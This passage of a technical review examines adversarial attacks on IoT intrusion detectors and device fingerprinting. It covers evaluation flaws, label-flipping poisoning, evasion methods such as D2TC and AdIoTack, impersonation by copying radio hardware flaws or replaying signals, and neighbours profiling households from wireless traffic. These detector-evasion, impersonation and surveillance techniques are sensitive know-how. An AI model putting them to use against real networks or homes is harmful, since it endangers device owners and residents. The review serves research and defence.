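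Another test replaced every scaled feature x with 1 − x, which swapped high and low packet rates. The accuracy of both networks stayed the same, to two decimal places, on all eleven datasets, although this change should badly confuse a detector that recognises floods by their high packet rates. Zakariyya and colleagues suggest that inverting the data may matter less for network traffic than for images. A simpler explanation is that each network gave the same answer for every record.

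The size of the perturbations supports the same conclusion. Zakariyya's doctoral thesis describes perturbation budgets from 0 to 1 for features that also range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 1, an attacker can change any attack record into an exact copy of a normal one, so no detector that distinguishes the two can be robust. The PGD results in the table above probably come from this setting. For the Danmini doorbell at a budget of 1, the thesis reports leads of 0.6 and 2.0 points for two versions of the efficient network, and the PGD results in the table differ by 0.58 and 1.95 points.

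On data from the SimpleHome 1003 camera, clean accuracy was 97.73% after both 10 and 100 passes through the training data, while the efficient network's accuracy under PGD rose from 77.43% to 97.29%. The paper presents this as growing robustness, but it could also happen if the network gives almost the same output for every record, on a scale from 0 for "attack" to 1 for "normal". Training would then move this output towards 0.023, the share of normal records, because that constant gives the lowest loss. As the output moved further from the threshold, an attacker would find it harder to push a record across, even though the network had not become any better at recognising attacks.

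This also explains how accuracy could fall at all under PGD, which cannot affect a network that gives the same output for every input. These networks probably gave nearly all clean records the same label but still responded slightly to their inputs, so a large perturbation could change some labels.

### Training on flipped labels

In the poisoning test, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, changing "attack" to "normal" and vice versa. They then tested the models on correctly labelled records from the PT-737E camera.

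| Model | Clean training labels | Half of the labels flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 92.52% | 7.48% |
| Gradient boosting | 92.58% | 10.01% |
| AdaBoost | 92.47% | 11.05% |
| Ordinary network | 92.52% | 9.55% |
| Efficient network | 92.52% | 92.52% |

Gradient boosting and AdaBoost both combine many small decision trees. The support vector machine's two results add up to exactly 100%, apparently because it switched from labelling everything "attack" to labelling everything "normal".

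Zakariyya and colleagues take the last row as evidence that their simpler, regularised model resists poisoning. But flipping a random half of the labels makes an attack record as likely to be labelled "normal" as "attack". The model cannot have learnt to detect attacks from those labels, even though it still scores 92.52%. It probably gave its usual answer, while the other models gave the opposite one.

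A model that always gives the most common label would not change its answer under smaller amounts of poisoning. If an attacker flips 30% of the camera's labels, 67% of the training records are still labeled "attack". The two labels become equally common only when half are flipped. This agrees with the paper's results for the camera, where the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply only at 50%.

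The order of the training records could weaken the argument. The printed procedure shuffles the records and flips the labels of the first half. If the program then trains on them in that order, every pass ends with correctly labelled data, which could reverse some of the damage from the flipped labels. But the same would have been true for the ordinary network, which scored 9.55%.

### Other explanations

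A working detector is very unlikely to have matched the base rate by coincidence. It could do so on one dataset if its missed attacks and false alarms added up to the number of normal records, but it would have to do this on all nine datasets and keep the same accuracy when every feature was inverted.

PGD might have failed because the network's gradients were too small for it to follow. This can happen when a network's output is very close to 0 or 1, even if the network distinguishes attack traffic from normal traffic. Small gradients could explain the high accuracy under PGD and FGSM, but not the results for inverted features or flipped labels, because neither of those tests uses gradients with respect to the inputs.

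The starting weights could have made the networks give a constant answer. They were all positive, with a mean of about 0.5, so a unit with 128 inputs would initially multiply the average input by about 64. After a few layers, the sums could become so large that the final activation function gives almost the same output for every record. But the starting weights would not affect the support vector machine or the two tree-based models, which also scored close to the base rate on the camera's clean data.

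A fault in preparing the data would explain the results of all five models. If shuffling, for example, had separated the labels from their records, no model could do better than the base rate. A mistake in calculating accuracy is also possible, in which case the networks may work but the tables are of little use for judging their robustness. The method can evidently learn in other settings, since a federated version reached 91 to 98% accuracy on images of handwritten digits, which fall into ten classes of similar size.

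Finally, the network might rank records correctly but have a badly chosen threshold. It could give attacks an output of 0.02 and normal records 0.10, and still label both "attack" because the threshold is 0.5. Moving the threshold would then make the network a useful detector. The Kitsune results give no sign of this, but they come only from perturbed records. The code is public, so anyone with the data could check by counting the correct and incorrect labels in each class.

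The data are good enough for accurate detection. The autoencoders of Meidan and colleagues caught every attack on these nine devices with few false alarms. In Zakariyya's thesis, an optimised version of LightGBM, another program that combines small decision trees, reached 99.90% on a sample of N-BaIoT, while four other tree-based models scored about 89%. A model that gave the same answer for every record could not match 99.90% on any of the nine devices, because it would score at most 98.43%.

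The LightGBM result also needs checking. The optimised settings include trees with only two leaves and a learning rate of 0.0001, so each tree makes only a tiny correction to the model's initial guess. Unless the program built thousands of trees, the model should have stayed close to that guess, and the thesis does not list the number of trees. The results of Meidan and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a detector can separate attacks from normal traffic in this dataset.

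### Better measures, worked out for one doorbell

A test set with 20% of the Danmini doorbell's records contains about 193,750 attacks and 9,910 normal records. The table compares a program that labels everything "attack" with an imaginary detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal records.

| Measure | Always "attack" | Useful detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 95.13% | 95.19% |
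| Precision | 95.13% | 99.95% |
| Recall | 100% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| False alarm rate | 100% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 97% |

Accuracy is nearly the same for the two, and F1 is slightly higher for the useless one. F1 combines precision and recall, and neither counts correctly recognised normal records. In their 2022 paper, Zakariyya and colleagues rightly warn that accuracy is not enough for imbalanced data, and they recommend precision and F1 instead. That advice works when attacks are rare, but here attacks are the largest class.

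Balanced accuracy does give that credit. It is the average of the share of attacks labelled correctly and the share of normal records labelled correctly:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A detector that gives every record the same label has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the mix of records. Balanced accuracy is also about 50% for the four rows of Kitsune results worked out above. The false alarm rate would have shown the problem even more directly.

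Balanced accuracy can still overstate how useful a detector is in a household. If the doorbell sends one packet a second and the detector judges each one separately, a false alarm rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day. A household would probably switch this detector off, even though its balanced accuracy is 97%. A more useful evaluation first sets an acceptable number of false alarms, then measures how many attacks the detector catches within that limit.

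Suppose the limit on false alarms is 0.1%. The researcher sets the threshold so that no more than about 10 of the doorbell's 9,910 normal test records set off an alarm, and reports the share of attack records that do. The threshold should be set on a separate set of normal records, so that the test data don't influence it. If a program gives every record the same score, no threshold is useful, because the program either flags every record, which breaks the limit, or flags none and catches no attacks.

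The same measure works for evasion. The researcher keeps the threshold fixed, perturbs only the attack records and remeasures the detection rate. If it falls from 95% to 40%, the attacker has hidden 55% of the attack records. Zakariyya and colleagues instead measured robustness as clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. A smaller difference counts as better, so a detector that always gives the same answer would be rated perfectly robust because its accuracy doesn't change.

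Detection rates should also be broken down by attack type. Counts in *A novel hybrid feature selection and ensemble-based machine learning approach* show that BASHLITE's junk-data attack makes up only 3% of the doorbell's attack records. A detector could miss all of them and still have 97% recall.

Removing duplicate records can make the imbalance between botnets even greater. In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Day Botnet Detection for IoT Networks with Real-World Edge Deployment*, Mirai made up 92.9% of the N-BaIoT attacks that remained. The study reports AUROC for each botnet, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack record as more suspicious than a random normal one. The detector had not seen these attacks in training, and it scored 0.73 for Mirai but only 0.53 for BASHLITE, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

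## Perturbations that a real sender of traffic can produce

The attacks on the BoT-IoT classifier changed the numbers in each record directly, but a botnet operator can only send packets. The operator therefore cannot produce many of the records that a gradient attack generates.

### One flow and three numbers that must agree

A flow is a series of packets exchanged between the same two endpoints. Suppose a hijacked camera sends 10 packets totalling 1,000 bytes, so the mean packet size is 100 bytes. A gradient attack is allowed to change each feature by up to 10%, and the gradient points towards more packets, fewer total bytes and a larger mean packet size.

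| | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Can a sender produce it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original flow | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| After the gradient attack | 11 | 900 | 110 | No |
| After adding a 64-byte packet | 11 | 1,064 | 96.7 | Yes |

Each change in the gradient attack is small, but together they are impossible, because 11 packets with a mean of 110 bytes contain 1,210 bytes, not 900. A sender could raise the mean to 110 by adding one packet of 210 bytes, but that would also raise the total, which the attack needed to lower. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, calls such unintended changes side-effect features, a term it credits to Pierazzi and colleagues. Their framework considers which changes an attacker can make, whether the altered object still does its job, whether the changes survive preprocessing and whether the result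 is plausible.

Network standards rule out other records. *AdIoTack*, a 2022 paper by Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, gives the example of a record with at least ten packets but no more than 100 bytes. Such a record is impossible on Ethernet because a frame, the unit in which a local network carries a packet, has at least 64 bytes even if it carries no data, so ten frames take up at least 640 bytes.

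The sender also cannot take back packets it has already sent, so a flow with 10 packets can grow to 11 but cannot shrink to 9. The attacker can plan to send fewer packets from the start, but the flood then does less damage.

The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) illustrates this with the shortest and longest gaps between packets. A perturbation that makes the shortest gap longer than the longest one produces an impossible record. A smaller increase keeps the record valid, but the packets may then arrive too slowly to overload a server, in which case a detector that labels the traffic "normal" is correct.

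*NetDiffuser* (2026), a study of generated attack traffic, argues that a detector would probably flag contradictory values. An ordinary classifier has no rule for this, but a defender could easily add one that checks whether the packet count times the mean packet size equals the total size. The rule would expose tampering with the monitoring software but would not stop a sender, whose traffic always produces consistent numbers.

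Perturbations to images are kept small so that people don't notice them, but network traffic has less need to resemble the original. According to *PLAA* (2026), which describes packet-level attacks, it matters more that malicious traffic obeys the protocol. An attacker can therefore make large changes as long as the traffic is valid and the attack still works.

### D2TC: three features under the attacker's control

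Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, designed an attack called Distance to Target Center (D2TC) to work within these limits. They grouped the 13 features of a flow record by how much the sender can control each one.

| Sender's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect | Total packets, total bytes, three packet rates |
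| None | Packets received, bytes received, protocol, source port, destination port |

D2TC shifts one or more of the three directly controlled features towards their average in normal traffic, and brings any value outside the permitted range back inside it. The division between features the sender controls directly and those it does not is only approximate. A sender can often choose its source port, which gives a real attacker more freedom than the study allows. But extra packets may prompt extra replies, so the number of packets received does not always stay the same.

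The attack is black-box and assumes an outsider who builds a similar network, records its traffic and trains surrogates of the detector on it. In the experiment, however, Debicha and colleagues split BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT in half between attacker and defender, giving each over 24,000 records from the first dataset and over 40,000 from the second. The attacker therefore had examples from the same laboratory networks as the defender, which a real outsider would not have. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* raises a similar concern about other attacks that avoid querying the target, since they still need data representative of the victim's network.

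The defender used four kinds of model, none of them a neural network: k-nearest neighbours, which labels a record according to the most similar training records; a decision tree; a random forest; and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Before the attack, all four scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1. Under D2TC, XGBoost's detection rate for DDoS attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor attacks, which give an intruder hidden access to a device, every model's detection rate fell from over 90% to under 10%.

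Changing the duration alone was often enough to hide a DoS attack. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack, and on BoT-IoT it was at most 1.17 seconds. The effect of such changes, which Debicha and colleagues call subtle, depends on how long the flow is. An extra second hardly matters to a flow that lasts a minute, but it makes a flow that lasts a tenth of a second eleven times as long and cuts its packet rate to an eleventh. The attacker might then need many more flows to do the same damage. The researchers altered flow records without sending the traffic, so they did not test whether the attacks still worked.

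The proposed defence places a filter in front of the intrusion detector. The filter contains 13 small detectors, each checking one feature for signs of alteration. It combines the detectors' outputs, giving more weight to the reliable ones, using either a Bayesian rule or a Dempster-Shafer rule, another way of combining uncertain evidence. The table shows the average of the detection rates for attacks prepared on each of the attacker's four surrogates.

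| Defender's model | No filter | Bayesian filter | Dempster-Shafer filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| K-nearest neighbours | 49.3% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Random forest | 52.5% | 66.5% | 69.8% |
| Decision tree | 52.3% | 60.3% | 64.5% |
| XGBoost | 63.5% | 70.3% | 74.3% |

Debicha and colleagues describe the improvement as more than 20%. With the better rule, it is 11 to 19 percentage points, which is more than 20% of the original rate for three of the four models. Between a quarter and just over a third of the altered attacks still got through.

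The Bayesian filter lowered detection from 50% to 39% when the defender used a decision tree and the attacker prepared the records on a random forest. A filter that only blocks suspicious traffic cannot make the detector behind it miss more attacks, so the tests with and without the filter may have used different records, or the filter may not work as described.

The paper claims that performance on normal traffic is unaffected, but it gives no false alarm rate for the filter, and the detection rates mean little without one. The full defence also takes about 2.3 times as long per decision as a single classifier.

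### AdIoTack: disguised floods on a live network

Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested their attack with real packets on a laboratory network of nine consumer devices at UNSW Sydney. Once a minute, a random forest used 16 packet and byte counts to recognise each device. It raised an alarm if its confidence fell below the device's usual range.

The attacks were reflection attacks, in which an attacker sends the device requests that appear to come from the victim, and the device floods the victim with replies. The researchers hid the flood by adding other packets that made the remaining counts consistent with the device's normal behaviour. The extra packets amounted to 2% of the attack traffic for a flood using TCP connection requests and 14% for one using SSDP, a protocol that devices use to find each other.

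Such a small number of packets could hide a flood because the forest was trained only on normal traffic. A tree might distinguish a media player from a light switch by whether the device sends more than 100 packets a minute. A flood of 1,000 packets a minute also passes that test because the tree has no upper limit.

In a live test on a Belkin switch, a Chromecast and a Netatmo camera, disguised floods ran for about 22 minutes. The detector missed all but one, which it caught when a network disruption lost some of the attacker's packets. It flagged undisguised floods of the same size.

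The attack failed on three other devices. A Samsung camera had already sent more SSDP traffic than the disguise allowed, and the attacker could not remove packets already sent. With a Philips Hue lightbulb and an Amazon Echo, the spoofed packets disrupted the network's delivery of traffic. A test that only changed numbers in a record would not have revealed these delivery problems. On a Belkin motion sensor, the success rate fell to 23% when the attack ran 30 seconds out of step with the detector, but the mistiming hardly affected the attack on the Chromecast.

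AdIoTack's results depend on an attacker who has a complete copy of the model and already controls a machine inside the network. AdIoTack uses real packets, but a real attacker is unlikely to know that much about the model. D2TC assumes an outsider but sends no packets, so neither shows that an outsider could evade a detector on a live network.

The detector may not have been very usable either. Pashamokhtari and colleagues list a false positive rate of 9% for the random forest, which would mean about 130 false alarms per device per day at one check a minute. Later they give the rate as 0.09%, possibly because they wrote the fraction 0.09 as a percentage.

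Their defence adds the missing upper limits, using the highest values seen for each device in training. The corrected forest caught 92% of the disguised attacks, including all of those that used SSDP. The TCP floods that still got through averaged 117 packets a minute, so an attacker can evade the detector only with a much smaller flood. This protects the victim, but would help less against an attack that needs only a few packets, such as a slow attempt to guess a password. The limits may also cause false alarms when a firmware update makes a device send more traffic than before.

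### Learning the limits from recorded traffic

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduces A2PM, a method that learns the limits on perturbations from data, which avoids the labor of writing a rule for every feature. For each type of attack, A2PM records the range of every numerical feature and the combinations in which categories such as protocol and port occur. It then changes numbers within their ranges and replaces whole combinations with others seen in the same type of attack. The attacker needs to know the features and see the model's labels, but does not need the model's weights.

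A traffic record is valid if it obeys the rules of the network, and coherent if it also keeps the characteristics of its type of attack. The FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks do not enforce either requirement.

Checking values against recorded ranges is an imperfect substitute for sending traffic. In the camera example, 11 packets, 900 bytes and a mean of 110 could each lie within the range for that attack and still be inconsistent with one another. Someone using A2PM has to specify which features belong together, and ranges alone do not ensure that their values agree. The method can also be too strict, because a real attacker may send valid traffic that nobody has recorded.

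In the 2023 study, Vitorino and colleagues used A2PM against three supervised tree-based models and an isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. They altered only attack records and allowed up to 30 attempts on each. The random forest's performance fell the least at separating attacks from normal traffic, while XGBoost was the most accurate at naming the type of attack. As in the earlier BoT-IoT experiment, there were few normal records, about 143 for testing, so false alarm rates would be imprecise.

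Adversarial training helped, even with just one altered copy of each attack record. But A2PM produced the perturbations for both training and testing, so the benefit may not extend to other attacks. The researchers also warn that training on impossible records can teach a model patterns that never occur in real traffic and make it perform worse.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, avoid impossible records by training only on perturbations that obey protocol rules. The benefit is unclear because their abstract gives two different accuracies, 70.6% and 90.6%, for the defended model at a perturbation budget of 0.10.

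### How realistic the published attacks are

In their August 2026 review, Alsaidlani and colleagues found that industrial studies favour white-box attackers and rarely compare them with weaker ones. Three of the 28 attack studies tested more than one level of attacker knowledge, and only one compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same target. For intrusion detection, the reviewers consider the minimum for a realistic test to be a grey-box attacker, who can observe the traffic and the detector's outputs but not its gradients.

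Some attacks still succeed under more realistic conditions. One study in the review tested an attack on an intrusion detector, using a test system in which a real Siemens controller ran simulated water tanks. The altered packets had to obey the protocol, stay within legal values and keep their malicious content. The attack evaded detection in 21% of cases for injected data, 81% for altered function codes (which tell the controller what operation to perform) and 100% for reconnaissance. The attacker can probably alter reconnaissance packets more freely, since an injected value has to be the one that causes the damage.

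The reviewers also discuss an attack on neural detectors in which a generative network produced packet traffic that kept its malicious purpose. It achieved up to 99% evasion but only 30% transferability across several neural networks, including Kitsune, so an attacker who prepared traffic on the wrong model would have much less success. Another black-box attack reduced detection from 100% to zero by learning from the detector's responses, but it took about 600 training episodes, and most operators would notice that much probing.

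*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, November 2026), which uses N-BaIoT, explicitly distinguishes weaknesses in a model from attacks that someone could send. The researchers tested XGBoost and two models pretrained on many tables, which classify new records using labelled examples. They let the attacker change all 114 features they had kept. They call the result "model-space vulnerability" and say it does not show that matching traffic could exist.

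The distinction matters especially for N-BaIoT, where one packet changes many features at once. Nassiri and colleagues kept each feature within the range seen in the data, but this does not make the features consistent with one another.

They also compared the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. When each feature could change by up to half a standard deviation, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct labels on N-BaIoT, while noise changed 26.1%. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the model's sensitivity to any disturbance. On CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of conventional network traffic, the attack beat noise by only 0.6 percentage points against one of the other models at the same limit, although it would have looked highly effective without the comparison.

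### What an unconstrained test can establish

Unconstrained tests overstate what a sender can do, but they are cheap. They need only a model and a dataset, while AdIoTack needed a network of real devices. They can also give a worst case. If B contains every perturbation within a budget and S contains those that a sender can produce, then

max over δ in both B and S of J(x + δ) ≤ max over δ in B of J(x + δ)

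where J is the model's loss. A detector that withstands every perturbation in B also withstands the sendable ones in B, so nobody needs to work out which ones those are.

This guarantee has two gaps. First, an attack may not find the worst perturbation, as the weak PGD results on BoT-IoT suggested, so a failed attack does not prove that the detector is safe. AdIoTack's search has the same weakness, although Pashamokhtari and colleagues describe their white-box test as revealing all loopholes. The search does not revise earlier choices, and processing the trees in a different order often uncovered new attacks.

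A real attacker also does not have to stay within the budget. Adding one 210-byte packet to the camera's flow raises the byte count by 21%, which exceeds the 10% limit. A test with a small budget can therefore overstate the threat by including impossible records and understate it by excluding easy changes.

Even so, Pashamokhtari and colleagues have good reason to assume a white-box attacker, because a defender should not have to rely on the model staying secret. Researchers can sensibly start with a strong unconstrained attack and a generous budget. If the detector fails, they can then test whether real packets produce the same effect.

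### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents criminals using adversarial perturbations to get IoT traffic past a deployed detector. Pashamokhtari and colleagues believed they were the first to carry out such an attack on a real network of IoT devices, and they used their own equipment. They mention a McAfee report on malware that bypassed machine-learning security software in 2018, but do not link it to IoT traffic. Alsaidlani and colleagues found that only a few of the studies they reviewed had tested their methods in real industrial environments.

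The lack of documented evasions is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful evasion sets off no alarm. But attackers may have little need for evasion while so many devices still have their factory password and no detector monitoring them.

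## Recognising individual devices from their hardware and signals

A device usually identifies itself to a network with a password, an address or a certificate, and an attacker can copy any of these onto another device. On a network with hundreds of identical sensors, the operator might never notice the second device. Recognising the type of product from its traffic does not help if both devices are the same make and model. The operator has to recognise the individual device from something harder to copy, such as small manufacturing differences in its chips or its radio.

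### Forty-five boards with identical software

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, Pedro Miguel Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tried to tell apart 45 Raspberry Pis (small single-board computers) that all ran the same software. The boards came from four models, with 10 to 15 of each.

A clock's error can't be measured with the same clock, so the method times one component against another. For example, the program counts the graphics chip's cycles while the processor sleeps for 120 seconds. If that chip ran at 500 MHz, it would complete 60 billion cycles, and a difference of one part in a million would change the count by 60,000. The method also times calculations, memory operations, and 100 storage reads and 100 storage writes. To keep other programs from disturbing the timings, the researchers fixed the chips' frequencies and gave the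 measuring program top priority and, where possible, its own processor core.

Each record has 215 numbers. The neural network takes a series of ten consecutive records and passes it through an LSTM layer of 64 units and then a convolutional layer. It has 45 outputs, one for each board. On test data it labelled 96.0% of the series correctly, including at least 80% of those from each board. XGBoost, the best method that used single records, reached 90.6%.

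The storage timings make up 200 of the 215 numbers. A Raspberry Pi normally keeps its files on a removable memory card, so the network may partly be recognising the card instead of the board. The same kind of network reached 71.5% when the researchers used a different set of features with only two of the storage timings. They had also replaced individual values with averages and extremes, so the storage timings may not explain the whole drop. Swapping cards between boards would show how much the network relies on the card.

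The method is also slow. Each record includes 138 seconds of sleeping, so ten records take at least 23 minutes. That is acceptable for checking that an installed sensor is still the same one, but not for deciding whether to let a new device connect.

### Changing the temperature

Heat alters the frequency of the crystals that drive a device's clocks, so an attacker might make a board unrecognisable by warming it. To test this, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues sorted each board's records by temperature, from about 30 °C to over 60 °C. They trained one network on the coolest 80% and tested it on the hottest 20%, then did the reverse with another.

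Accuracy was 96.2% on the hottest records and 93.9% on the coolest. For the least recognisable board, it fell from 80% to 64% on the hottest records and 67% on the coolest. The researchers suggest accepting a board if at least half of its records are labelled correctly. Every board would still pass at that threshold, but a threshold of 70% would reject two genuine boards.

These results probably understate the risk. Nobody heated a board beyond the temperatures already in the dataset. Sorting by temperature also spread the training records across all 100 days of the experiment, whereas the ordinary test kept the records in their original order and so presumably tested on the last 20 days. If the boards' timings drifted over those months, the drift would have lowered accuracy only in the ordinary test, making the effect of temperature look smaller than it was.

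### Passing as a chosen board

The evasion attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong label. The researchers chose one target board from each of the four models and altered the records of other boards of the same model to make the network mistake them for the target's. The attacker had full knowledge of the network.

The board measures itself and reports the results to a server, so an attacker who controls its software can report any numbers, whereas a sender attacking a botnet detector could not set the numbers in a record directly. The feature-space attack is therefore fairly realistic here, except that few attackers would have the network's weights. An attacker who had recorded the real board's measurements could send those instead. The paper assumes that encryption and protected software prevent such recordings.

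The table shows the share of altered records that the network labelled as the target.

| Attack | Limit on each change | No defence | Distillation | Adversarial training | Both defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 30.6% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 15.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.5 | 88.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.05 | 85.4% | 79.5% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
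| PGD | 0.6 | 88.2% | 27.4% | 11.6% | 12.4% |

The momentum method carries over part of its direction from one step to the next, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Without a defence, it and the other two iterative attacks easily passed the 50% rule. (The paper's text also puts FGSM above 85%, but its table gives 30.6%, so the text probably means PGD.)

Adversarial training here meant adding a fixed set of perturbed records to the training data. Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, such as 70% for one board and 20% for another, instead of only the correct label. The aim is to make the output change more gradually as the input changes. The defences lowered accuracy on unaltered records by about two percentage points. Combining them made training unstable, and the researchers needed several attempts to get a working network.

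Distillation alone was a weak defence. The momentum method still succeeded 79.5% of the time, even though its limit on the size of changes was one-tenth of the basic iterative method's. Distillation cut the basic method's success from 88.2% to 30.2%, but that method could have made every change the momentum method made. It failed because it did not find them, so the 30.2% reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. A better attack might also do more damage to the network with both defences.

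On the other hand, the success rates reported after adversarial training may be overstated. Four weaker attacks, which the table leaves out, each succeed between 8.4% and 9.5% of the time against the two networks with adversarial training. The four targets are 8.9% of the 45 boards, and these networks recognise about 94% of unaltered records, so the targets' correctly recognised records would make up about 8.4% of all records. The program may therefore have counted the targets' own records as successful impersonations, although the paper describes using only the other boards' records. This is not conclusive, since one of the four attacks fell to 6.0% with distillation alone. If the program did count them, the 17.8% in the last column would mean that about 10% of the impostors' records succeeded.

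The paper reports that the combined defence was best against seven of eight attacks, but its table supports this for only four. Most of the protection came from adversarial training. The paper also treats a rise in "loss sensitivity" from 5.1 to 6.8 as an improvement, although by its own definition a lower value suggests a more robust network. All the success rates are averages, so one impostor could pass the 50% rule even when the average is 18%.

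### Radio signals: any error or a chosen identity

A receiver can identify a transmitter from small flaws in its hardware, without relying on the device's software. If the transmitter's oscillator runs one part in a million too fast, an 868 MHz signal shifts by 868 Hz. The amplifier also distorts the signal slightly, and the two components that make up a digital radio signal never match perfectly. The message remains readable, but a neural network can learn to recognise the pattern of flaws.

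For *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification* (2021), Bao, Lin and colleagues collected 200 signals from each of eight amplifiers of the same model, using a cable to exclude environmental effects. In the untargeted attacks, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew, approaching the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Larger steps also made the iterative attacks stronger. Under PGD, accuracy levelled off about five percentage points lower with steps of 0.0005 than with 0.0001.

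FGSM eventually did more damage than the iterative attacks. Bao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the signal, but the iterative attacks' steps may also have been too small to use the whole permitted perturbation. The same may have happened with PGD in the BoT-IoT experiment.

Making the network output a particular wrong label takes a larger perturbation than making it output any wrong label. In one test, a perturbation of 0.0002 was enough to make the network misidentify the second amplifier, but making it output "amplifier 4" took 0.0018, nine times as much. The attack's success also depended on the device. Raising the perturbation from 0.001 to 0.002 increased the success rate for one amplifier from 20.0% to 67.5%, but had little effect on another.

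Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, found a similar difference between untargeted and targeted attacks with ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system. An untargeted PGD perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power cut accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. At the same power, a targeted attack made the network identify only 21.3% of packets as the chosen device, and their formula for this rate appears to include that device's own packets, about a tenth of the total. The targeted attack needed about a third of the signal's power, over 300 times as much, to reach 98.9%.

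For access control, impersonation matters more than other identification errors because it lets an outsider's device in with the privileges of a genuine one. If the network classifies a genuine sensor as another device, the operator may lock the sensor out, which interrupts the service and could be dangerous if the sensor is a smoke detector. However, an intruder may not care which authorised device they impersonate, so the success rate against one chosen target can understate the risk of a break-in.

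### Copying the flaws

PGD needs a new perturbation for every signal, which is impractical when packets are already in the air. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a universal perturbation, a single waveform that the attacker adds to every packet. They prepared it on a different group of LoRa devices and a different kind of neural network, and allowed for the time an attacker needs to detect a packet. The perturbation still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified, although its power was less than 2% of the signal's. But they added it to the network's input on a computer, so the experiment did not show that the waveform would still work after transmission.

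Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, argue that an impostor also has to send a readable message. They tried to impersonate 12 small Bluetooth boards. A small PGD perturbation did only a few percentage points better than guessing, which would succeed 8.3% of the time. A perturbation five times as large succeeded about 63% of the time when the attacker had the victim's model and receiver, but it corrupted 14.6% of the transmitted bits.

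One attack copies the target device's hardware flaws. A neural network estimates eight of these flaws from the target's signals, including its frequency error and the mismatch between its signal components. The attacker then generates a new message with the same flaws. With 12 devices, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time without access to the victim's model or receiver. With 31 devices, it succeeded between 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for guessing.

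Those figures come from feeding the signals directly into the victim's classifier. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui transmitted them, the attack succeeded less often as the signal weakened, although correcting for flaws in the attacker's transmitter recovered much of the loss. The best defence was to train the classifier on how the signal's phase changes from moment to moment instead of on the raw signal. This made impersonation harder and improved recognition of genuine devices in new settings.

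An attacker may need only a recording of a device's signal to impersonate it. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that replayed signals passed as an authorised device 95.96% of the time. The classifier had labels only for the four authorised transmitters, so it could reject an unknown device only when its confidence was low, and a confidence threshold gave too little protection. Besides the hardware flaws, the classifier had learnt features of the surroundings and the message, which an attacker can reproduce more easily.

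A hardware fingerprint is useful as an extra check on a device that also has a cryptographic key, but it should not replace the key.

### What a neighbour can learn

Outsiders can use the same methods that help an operator recognise devices to learn which devices a household owns. Encryption hides the content of packets but usually leaves their size and timing visible. In the AdIoTack experiment, a random forest recognised household devices from only 16 packet and byte counts. Azizi and colleagues found that a model could still recognise six of 21 device types after two years without retraining, which would be useful to a long-term observer as well as a network owner.

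Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Namvar and others in which models identified devices from network traffic with over 90% accuracy. A neighbour would probably identify devices less accurately, because they may receive only some of the packets and have no labelled examples from the home.

Even so, a neighbour can learn a lot without a neural network. For *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), researchers furnished an apartment with smart plugs, bulbs, laptops and phones, and placed Wi-Fi and Bluetooth receivers behind a wall. They could tell whether each device was a smart device or one that a person operates, and they identified most devices more precisely from their Bluetooth traffic. Signal strength showed roughly where the devices were, and activity at different times of day suggested what each area was used for. Phones also broadcast requests for Wi-Fi networks,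 which helped the researchers fill gaps in the residents' weekly schedules.

A follow-up, *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026), describes how a casual attacker could do this with ordinary hardware and simple scripts. The attacker first looks up the manufacturer codes in the devices' network addresses, then sets thresholds on packet volume to tell whether each device is active, idle or off. With three receivers at different points, the attacker can also estimate a device's position from its signal strength and track a phone through the walls.

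A single record that a bulb is on reveals little, but a month of these records could show when the residents sleep, go to work and leave the home empty.

### Disguising the household's traffic

Residents can also use perturbations to hide what their devices are doing. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2025 paper on camouflaging IoT traffic, is part of research on doing this with padding, which adds meaningless data, and traffic shaping, which changes when packets leave.

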